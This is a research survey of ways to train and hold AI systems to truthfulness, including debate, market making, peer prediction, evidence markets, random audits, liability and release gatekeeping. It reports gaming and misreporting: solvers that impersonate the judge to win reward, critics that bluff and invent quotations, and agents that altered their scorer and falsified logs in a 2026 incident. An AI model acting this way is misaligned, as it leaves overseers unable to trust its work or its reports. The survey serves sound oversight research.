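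The wait also limits which claims a market can check. If an AI system states that a new chemical is safe for thirty years of use, a contract on that claim would tie up money for thirty years, and few people would trade it. A contract on next year's animal tests would attract more traders and settle sooner, but its price would be a forecast of the test results only, and toxicologists would still have to judge what those results imply for people.

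## Debate, market making and peer prediction as ways to train AI

Training a model takes far more judgments than referees, juries or human traders could supply. Some researchers therefore keep an institution's rules and let AI systems fill most of the roles. Debate borrows from the courtroom, and market making borrows from prediction markets. Peer prediction rewards a model when its answer helps predict what other models will answer, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is true.

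### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The winner receives the reward, so training should favour honesty if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, if one model claims that a flawed 200-step proof is valid, the other can point to a faulty step, and a judge who has no time to check the whole proof can check just that step.

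In principle, debate lets judges settle questions far beyond their own ability. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the original proof that, with optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work. A polynomial amount grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, and PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems are probably much too hard for the judge to solve alone.

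Real debaters don't play optimally. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate, so the honest debater can't show the judge which step is wrong. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, that aims to reduce the problem. The judge also has to recognise an error when someone points it out, which the theory assumes.

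### Early experiments

In the 2018 paper's image test, debaters revealed details that helped a limited judge classify a picture. Later tests used long stories with comprehension questions. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. By 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had good results with AI debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

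The design of these tests favoured debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such an adviser would do no better than chance, whereas a real AI adviser is usually right. The debaters could also quote passages that the judge had never seen, so some of the benefit came from passing on evidence. When another team let judges see all the evidence in 2024, debate did not consistently beat having judges answer the question directly. People who judge superhuman claims will often also have the proof or data in front of them but be unable to tell whether it is right.

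### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges talked to a single adviser instead, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after).

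The improvement is probably real, but it doesn't show that debate led people to the truth. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 judges, so the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. That range includes 50%, the share who would have been right if the debates had only weakened people's misconceptions and left them guessing.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not help. Of the people in discussion groups, 63.0% were right before they talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of all verdicts. A developer could train on these verdicts alone, but would then have no training signal for most questions.

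These debates gave judges no hint of which answer the AI system preferred. In practice people often know, and this can distort their judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot they knew to be right most of the time. They were right on 55% of the questions before the conversation and 71% after. The chatbot alone was right on 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

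However, accepting every answer would have given a detection rate of zero and still been 75% accurate overall, because only one answer in four was wrong. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so another experiment should confirm the result. In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

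Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Anthropic's 2022 oversight experiments, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

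### When the judge is also an AI system

Training by debate would usually need AI judges. Carro and colleagues had weaker models judge their debates and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

They also formed panels of AI judges and told some of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Panels made up of copies of one model seem to add little except pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but forcing three identical judges to agree lowered their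 accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI judge benefits from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. This is a fairer test than the earlier ones because no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judge's detection rate for incorrect solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than when it heard only the proposer, and it rejected about as many correct solutions.

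In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily measure both conditions before relying on a critic. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent objection may be enough for tasks like these.

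### Training a model against a critic

All of these studies tested models that had already been trained. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. The same model learned two roles, solver and critic, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were for the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

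Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% through training almost every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

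The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, the critic did exploit the judge, although the solver's accuracy rose.

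Debate may also have worked better because the models lie badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the advantage its title describes. Today's models are heavily trained to be truthful. A model rewarded for winning from either side might learn to lie better, and the honest debater would then need a better argument or a better judge.

Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, since a critic can point to a line and the judge can recalculate it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones where there is no objective answer to check against. Even in mathematics, a critic they rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. In a separate run, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions itself, and it learned to do so accurately, which suggests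 that the difficulty lies in persuading the judge.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger's market making, proposed in 2020, needs only one model to argue. A second model, the market maker, forecasts what a person will believe about a claim after reading all the arguments. The arguing model earns a reward for each argument that moves the forecast, in either direction. Suppose the forecast is 30%, and a one-sided argument raises it to 70%. If exposing a flaw in that argument would lower the forecast to 40%, the arguing model can earn a second reward by doing so. A good market maker would predict this and raise its forecast only to 40% after the first argument, so the misleading argument would earn little. The process stops when no new argument moves the forecast.

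A claim can be false even when the forecast is stable, because stability means only that the arguing model has found no further argument that would change this person's mind. If a proof contains an error that takes a year of study to understand, the person may remain 95% confident that the proof is correct however clearly the model explains the error. The model may also be unable to find the error. Or it may have found an argument that makes the person distrust every later objection, which also keeps the forecast stable. Debate has the same weakness because it also depends on what the judge can follow.

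Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested market making with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave a probability and another copy argued for changing it, and this repeated for up to ten judgements. The results varied widely between models. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 percentage points on each set, and Llama 70B gained 17 points on questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 gained at most 2.5 points and got worse on two sets, and both of OpenAI's open-weight models got worse on four.

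This experiment tested prompting, with no training and no person whose beliefs the market maker had to forecast. It therefore measured whether a model's answers improve when a copy argues with it, not whether the rewards would make a model honest. Gho and colleagues also ended the exchange when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, so 0.45, 0.60 and 0.55 would count as stable even though the answer had changed from no to yes. They acknowledge that they did not study deceptive participants, the case market making was designed for.

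### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from research on paying people for honest opinions that nobody can check. The version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted for language models uses a third model, the expert, which may be quite weak. The expert estimates how likely model B is to give a certain answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is the improvement:

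score = ln Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − ln Pr(B's answer)

Suppose two models, A and B, judge whether proofs are valid. Half of the proofs are valid, and each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 68% of the proofs (0.8² + 0.2²). If A reports its honest opinion, the expert raises the probability that B will agree from 50% to 68%. A then scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if B agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if B doesn't, for an average of 0.07. If A reports the opposite of what it believes, its average score is −0.21. Honesty therefore earns A a higher average score, and nobody needs to know which proofs are valid to compute it.

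The same formula also permits useless agreement. If both models call every proof valid, the expert predicts B's answer with certainty whether or not it has seen A's, so every score is ln 1 − ln 1, or zero. A model that starts answering honestly still scores zero, because the other model's answer never varies and so can't be predicted any better. Neither model gains by changing alone, so the agreement is an equilibrium.

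Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely the various answers are, no equilibrium gives a higher average reward than honesty. In the example, honesty gives each model an average of 0.07 and useless agreement gives zero, so both models would do better by coordinating on honesty. But some dishonest equilibria give the same reward as honesty. If both models always report the opposite of their opinions, their answers are just as useful for predicting each other, and each model still averages 0.07. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when starting beliefs differ, provided there are many varied participants and experts.

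In their slides, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why better-informed participants have an advantage. The puzzle is how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. People who know the correct answer can guess that most others will say 3, while those who say 3 are unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. An observer who can't solve the puzzle can still see which group predicts the other's answer.

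The experiments support part of the theory. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold difference in size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and lowers the answering model's score more.

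How well the method works depends heavily on the subject. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, but its results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive.

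Peer prediction also has trouble rewarding the knowledge that a superhuman system would contribute. If a model reports something that no other participant knows, the report doesn't help predict their answers, so it earns no reward. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and diverse group, in which a model can never be sure that it alone knows something, but in the slides they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. The scores also reward models for reporting what they believe, so a misconception that they all share would pass as an honest answer.

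### Bets that no event will settle

Traders in a prediction market are normally paid according to the outcome of an event, but some claims have no outcome that anyone can observe. For example, nobody will ever observe whether a different interest rate would have prevented a recession.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed for such questions. Participants give their probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability, say 10%. When it closes, it pays earlier participants according to how well their reports match the last one. Participants who expect the last forecaster to have read everyone's reports and added new information do best by giving their honest estimate. Honest reporting is again an equilibrium, but again nothing outside the market ties the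 reports to the truth. If everyone expects the last forecaster to repeat a popular mistake, participants earn more by repeating it too.

Other claims can be tested only in parts. One example is the claim that every attack on a computer system has an affordable defence. Listing defences can't verify it, because there may be attacks nobody has thought of, and an attack with no known defence can't refute it, because someone may find one later. Traders could still bet on it in stages. A doubter would name an attack, and a contract would pay if anyone demonstrated a defence within a year. This works like a debate in which the doubter picks the hardest case. Each result would be evidence about the general claim, but the market price of that claim would have to remain an estimate.

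### Selling half of the truth

Most of these methods reward a model for how its statement changes someone else's beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show with a small example how this can reward leaving things out. A buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller knows a claim that would raise this to 40%, and context that would then lower it to 20%. The buyer's forecast earns a logarithmic score, and the seller's payment is the improvement in that score.

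If the event happens, the claim alone improves the score by ln(0.4/0.1), or ln 4, and the claim with its context improves it by only ln 2. The buyer has to decide what the information is worth before knowing whether the event will happen, so the averages matter too. They follow from the same numbers:

| What the seller reveals | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't | Average gain the buyer expects | Average gain given all the facts |
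|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (40%) | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Claim and context (20%) | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The buyer would pay about seven times as much for half the truth, even though it makes the forecast worse on average. Letting the buyer inspect the claim before paying doesn't help, because the buyer can't tell from the claim that context is missing. A rater who scores an AI system's answer right after reading it is in the same position.

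Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose recursive inspection as a remedy. The buyer sends an AI agent to read the offers and bring back only what it decides to buy, so sellers don't give their information away. Before deciding, the agent can ask the market for information about the offers, then for information about that information, down to a fixed depth. In the example, a second seller could offer the agent the missing context while it considers the claim.

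The agent also has to keep the information it buys to assess other information. Suppose a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice, and boiled legumes are healthier than rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to assess the first and then discards it, the buyer will avoid legumes and eat the rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers should expect to do at least as well with their procedure as with any other that uses only purchased information.

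One proposal for training AI extends Hubinger's market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model take turns adding information until no copy can raise its expected reward by adding more. A person then scores each contribution in light of all the others, so a copy earns a reward for supplying missing context.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that this scheme can still suppress the truth. Suppose a misleading rebuttal to a correct claim takes little effort to make, but answering it takes 100 units of effort. The first copy will not make the claim, because another copy would rebut it and defending it would take too much effort. They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the effort needed to defend the truth, but have not done so. That effort could be very large for a superhuman claim, since someone has to explain the defence to a person who may lack the background to follow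 it.

### Paying traders for evidence

Prediction market prices don't reveal traders' reasons, another weakness that Hossain and colleagues try to fix by letting traders submit evidence as well as bets. The market uses the logarithmic scoring rule, but the rule's parameter *b* shrinks as good evidence accumulates, in a way that pays whoever supplied the evidence. The payment is largest when the market is most uncertain. If no outside event can settle the question, the market closes after a set number of pieces of evidence, and the winner is chosen by a lottery that favours the side with more support.

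The lottery stops traders from gaining much by withholding evidence that would hurt their bets, but it can also pick the side with less evidence. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of all the evidence. To guarantee that this trader can't shift a two-sided result by more than 2.5 percentage points, the lottery has to be so random that a side with all the evidence in its favour would win only 62% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that readers can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence itself.

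Someone still has to reject false, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. Hossain and colleagues give this job to a language model rather than use peer prediction, because the peers would also be traders with money on the result. Anyone who thinks the model has made a mistake can stake money on a challenge. The same model then decides whether the challenge succeeds, and the researchers concede that it remains a central point of failure. A trader who gets false evidence past the model would be paid for it and could profit again when it helps to settle the bet.

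## Turning verdicts into a training or release signal

Debate, market making and peer prediction reward a model for how its claims affect a judge or other models. A developer could instead use verdicts that institutions reach outside the laboratory, such as a finished replication, a court judgment or a settled bet. These verdicts are slow and few, while training needs a great many rewards quickly. There are four ways to bridge this gap, and a developer can combine them:

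| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after the verdict | A stored claim and the eventual verdict | A reward, often years later | Too slow and too rare for most training |
| Reward for a forecast | A claim and a predictor trained on past verdicts | An immediate reward | The model can learn to fool the predictor |
| Random audit | A small sample of claims for thorough examination | Penalties for errors, and an estimate of the error rate | Requires very large penalties if auditors miss many errors |
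| Conditional release or liability | A verdict on a system or on one of its statements | Permission to release the system, or a fine or damages | Affects the model only through its developer |

### Waiting for the verdict

The simplest method is to store each claim and reward or penalise the model when the verdict arrives. This works well when verdicts are quick. Google DeepMind, for example, trained its theorem-proving system AlphaProof on the verdicts of the Lean proof checker. Most institutions take far longer. Biomedical retractions take almost three years on average, and SCORE's replication results appeared at least seven years after the original papers. By then a developer will have replaced the model many times. The stored verdicts can help train later models, but those models may make different mistakes.

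A developer can avoid the wait by asking a model to judge studies that other researchers have already tried to replicate. But the model may have read about the replications during its initial training, so a correct answer might come from memory.

Most claims never receive a verdict. In Maier's survey, newspapers corrected only 1.9% of their flawed stories, so a developer who treated every uncorrected story as true would reward nearly all the flawed ones. Leaving out claims without a verdict avoids this mistake, but the model then learns only about the kinds of claims that somebody chose to challenge.

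Institutions also reverse their verdicts. In May 2020, a developer who rewarded a model for agreeing with the latest peer-reviewed evidence would have trained it to agree with *The Lancet*'s hydroxychloroquine paper. The retraction two weeks later would not have changed the model unless the developer noticed it and retrained the model.

### Rewarding a forecast of the verdict

A developer can also train a second model to predict what the institution would decide, and use that prediction as an immediate reward. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, discusses procedures that predict the result of a full evaluation using fewer resources. RLHF already works this way, except that its reward model predicts the verdict of a hurried rater instead of an institution. X's Community Writer is closer to the proposal, since it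 learned partly from volunteers' past ratings.

Better verdicts improve the predictor, but it is still easier to fool than the institution. Suppose it approves one false claim in ten. A model that writes 20 versions of a false claim has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved, if the approvals are independent. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever the predictor approves.

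Even a perfect predictor of the institution's verdicts would copy its blind spots, and so would an efficient market price. A model trained on those predictions therefore learns to satisfy referees, and it will be truthful only where referees can distinguish true claims from false ones.

### The arithmetic of audits

A developer who cannot afford a thorough verdict on every claim can pay for a random sample. Let *a* be the probability that the institution audits a claim, and *d* the probability that an audit catches a false one. A false claim that escapes detection earns *g* more than an honest claim would, and a false claim that the auditors catch costs a penalty *L*. The average advantage of making a false claim is then:

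*g*(1 − *ad*) − *Lad*

Honesty pays only if this is negative, which requires:

*L* > *g*(1 − *ad*)/(*ad*)

If an institution audits 5% of claims and its auditors detect 30% of the false claims they check, about the rate Schroter and colleagues measured for referees, the penalty has to be more than 66 times the gain. If the auditors detect 90%, 21 times is enough. Auditing 15% of claims with a 30% detection rate would also lower the required penalty to 21 times the gain, because tripling the number of audits has the same effect as tripling the detection rate.

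This formula assumes that auditors never reject an honest claim. If they do so at a false-alarm rate *f*, honest claims also risk the penalty, and the condition becomes:

*L* > *g*(1 − *ad*)/[*a*(*d* − *f*)]

If *f* is 5%, the required penalty rises to about 79*g* for the weaker audits and 22*g* for the stronger ones. At 79*g*, an honest claimant loses about 0.2*g* per claim on average to mistaken penalties, and may withhold true claims worth less than that. If auditors reject honest claims as often as false ones, no penalty can make honesty the better choice.

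Audits also help to estimate the share of claims that are false. If a share *q* is false and auditors catch every error, the chance of finding none in *n* random audits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. If auditors find no errors, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If they catch only a share *d* of false claims, the limit rises to roughly 3/(*nd*).

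A 5% sample of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would contain 36 papers and, with two or three referees each, would need only 72 to 108 reports. But if the referees found nothing wrong, the error rate across all the manuscripts could still be as high as 8% if referees catch every flawed paper, or 28% if they catch only 30% of them.

These limits hold only if the sample is random and the author can't predict it. Auditors who pick suspicious claims will find more errors, but they can't use the result to estimate how many errors the other claims contain.

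### Using audits to correct the forecasts

Audits can also remove much of the incentive to fool a predictor. Let *p* be the predictor's forecast, between 0 and 1, and let *v* be the auditors' verdict, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The developer sets the reward as follows:

reward without an audit = *p*

reward after an audit = *p* + (*v* − *p*)/*a*

Suppose the predictor gives a false claim a forecast of 0.9, and the audit rate *a* is 5%. In 19 cases out of 20, there is no audit and the model receives a reward of 0.9. In the other case, a correct audit changes the reward to 0.9 − 0.9/0.05, or −17.1. The average reward is zero, the same as if auditors had examined every claim. Survey statisticians use the same correction, the difference estimator, to adjust easily made predictions with a few careful measurements.

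The penalty in this example is 19 times the gain, which is what the first formula gives for perfect audits at a rate of 5%. The method is noisy because most false claims still earn 0.9, so training needs many examples before the rare large penalties outweigh those rewards. It also corrects only the predictor's errors. If the auditors accept a false claim, the model earns even more than the predictor would have given it.

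### What a penalty can mean

During training, a penalty is just a negative number, so a developer can set it at 66 times the gain without spending anything. But developers often cap or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which could shrink a penalty that has to be large to work.

A model can also avoid the penalty by hiding its errors better. In Wen and colleagues' disputed reading experiment, the raters' detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9% after RLHF. If such raters audited 5% of claims, the required penalty would rise from about 33*g* to 56*g*. A penalty that worked before training might be too small afterwards, so the developer would have to keep planting errors to measure the detection rate.

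The verdict also has to reach the training process unaltered. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident from a UN panel's report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating changed the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A model that can do this can score well without satisfying the auditors.

A fine or ban after release falls on the developer, giving it a reason to make the next version more truthful, or at least to make its false claims harder to detect. Fines large enough to deter are often impractical. If a false safety claim lets a company release a product early and earn $100 million, a penalty of 66 times the gain would be $6.6 billion. Many companies could not pay that, and few courts would impose it. Better audits and rules that block the release are more realistic deterrents, the latter because the company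 loses the gain.

### Judging AI statements before and after release

*Truthful AI* proposes two kinds of institution. One would certify a system before release by testing its answers, and the other would judge statements the system made afterwards. Both would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. These are easier to identify than lies because evaluators would not have to establish that the system intended to deceive.

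Certification can prevent harm because it comes before release, but it covers only questions that the evaluators thought of and could answer. A body that judges statements after release can deal with real cases, but it depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining, which very few people might do, as newspaper corrections show.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with claims they can't settle. A suggestion in the EA Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI* is to treat overconfident statements as negligent and allow suitably cautious ones. A system could then say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment much and that many people disagree, but it couldn't state as fact that the effect is small. The rule would discourage exaggeration, but it would also penalise a system that is justifiably confident because it knows more than its evaluators.

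Systems could also mislead people without breaking the rule. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a response on the Alignment Forum, lists implicit suggestion, emotional manipulation and falsehoods that fall just short of negligence as ways to do this. It expects the problem to be worst when misleading users helps a system do its task, which it thinks is usually the case. The seller in the previous section who left out half the truth would be hard to convict of negligent falsehood, because the claim was true.

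Existing law provides little of this. Oxford researchers examined European legislation, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and found that duties to tell the truth rarely apply to the private sector and mostly cover particular sectors, professions or state bodies (University of Oxford, 2024). The stalled Rule 707 would have a narrower effect, keeping unreliable AI conclusions out of American federal courts.

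X's rules for AI note writers are a small version of conditional release. If volunteers dislike a writer, it loses access to readers, so their verdict has an immediate effect. But the system measures helpfulness rather than truth, and an unhelpful note does much less damage than a false claim about a drug's safety.

### Testing whether people understand AI-generated research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a release condition for AI developers. Independent auditors would select an experiment or a change to a system and test whether the people responsible understand it. Nobody would have to settle whether a claim is true. The audits would cover research inside the laboratory, including work on unreleased models.

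The auditors study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. In the meeting, which might last ninety minutes, they ask the team to explain the design, the code, the process and the results. Team members may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. Someone on the team has to understand each important part, but the team doesn't have to explain why the underlying neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows.

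If the team failed, development of that piece of work and every release that depends on it would stop until the team could show that it had learned what was missing. After repeated failures, the unit would be suspended from releasing anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not be disciplined, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

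Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, and 17 would find a failure only about 58% of the time. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the first case would require 35 audits instead of 17.

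A pass shows that people understand the work, not that it is correct. A team could pass by clearly explaining a flawed experiment. A correct result that nobody on the team understood would fail, so the audits would delay some of the most advanced AI research until people understood it. Bodkin and colleagues accept this delay because they don't think review by other AI systems is an adequate substitute for human understanding.

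They also present evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. In a sample of open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments may also mean that the code improved or that reviewers discussed it elsewhere, so this is only indirect evidence that people understand less.

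Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and the people who proposed them expect the grading standards to need work. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make such audits possible, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

### Charging for reviewers' time

Every method so far takes reviewers' time, while submitting another AI-generated claim takes very little effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes charging for review in patent offices, courts and journals, except for claims that a computer can check, such as formal proofs.

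The charge depends on features that a computer can count, such as the number of pages and references. The institution divides each count by a typical value for older submissions to get *x*, and multiplies the results:

score = max(1, *x*₁) × max(1, *x*₂) × max(1, *x*₃) …

The full formula also lets the institution give some features more weight. A patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. An ordinary application scores 1 and enters the queue directly. If an application scores above the threshold, or a person exceeds their allowance of submissions, somebody has to wait at an office that verifies their identity. With a base wait of two hours and a threshold of 1, the application that scores 8 requires a 16-hour wait. The institution also limits the total time its reviewers spend each week, so they don't have to read faster when many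 more submissions arrive.

Naito requires time rather than money because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. But a company can hire people to wait. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had needed 16 hours, the company could have hired people at $30 an hour to cover them all for about $350,000. The time requirement would discourage people from submitting thousands of nearly worthless claims, but not a laboratory that expects a large benefit from each one.

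The requirements for submitting a claim would also be the same whether it was true or false. An institution could target false claims more directly by taking a cash deposit and returning it if the claim survives review. This would bring back the advantage for wealthy authors that Naito wants to avoid. The false-alarm rate would determine how many honest authors lost their deposits.

Nobody has implemented the full design. In Naito's simulations, it delayed reviewer overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That advantage usually disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. The simulations used assumed values for the most important quantities, so they are better evidence about what the design depends on than about how well it would work.

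Institutions have tried both fees and limits on what people submit. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the fifteenth and each page beyond the thirty-fifth. After it raised the charges for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, which suggests they partly reorganised their applications to avoid the fee. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

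### Journals for AI researchers

An institution could also require authors to supply the reviews that their work needs. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests this for research by AI agents. The person or organisation operating an agent would earn credits when the agent reviewed other papers adequately, and would use credits to submit a paper, so the supply of reviews would grow with the number of submissions. Longer or harder papers would require more credits.

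Agents might write superficial reviews to earn credits or agree to approve each other's papers. Törnberg therefore wants other reviewers to assess the reviews. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, use different model families. They would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Editors would keep their authority only while they performed well, and independent appeals could overturn their decisions. Operators would be accountable for their agents, since an agent can be copied or replaced at any time.

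Törnberg would also separate the judgment that a paper is sound from the judgment that it is important. Journals often reject sound replications and negative results because they seem unexciting, so acceptance is a confusing training signal. A model trained on these decisions might make its claims more surprising instead of more accurate. Separate verdicts would let a developer reward soundness alone. A journal could also revise its verdict on a paper as replications arrive, and flag later papers that depend on a disputed result.

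Törnberg designed and runs one such journal, MoltJournal, which takes submissions from AI agents and applies five of the proposal's seven principles, including required reviewing and separate verdicts on soundness. Törnberg reports no results from it and describes the principles as hypotheses to test. Researchers could run the same agents under different rules and give them papers with planted errors to see which rules lead them to find the most errors. That experiment would be hard to run with human scientists but fairly easy with copies of a model.

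### A person who can stop a release

A penalty on a company may mean little to the employee who approves a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for each important decision. They point out that other fields have long put someone with something to lose at a fixed point in the process. For example, a pharmacist reviews a prescription before the patient receives the drug, and a captain decides whether an aircraft takes off.

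Before a developer trains or releases a system, a written record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who made the decision. After a serious failure, a public review would examine whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings. Reviewers would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, because judging only the outcome encourages people to avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

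An outside supervisor would have the authority to stop training runs and releases. Laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none of them directly paid its own supervisor. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. The developer would then have to wait for the verdict before releasing the system.

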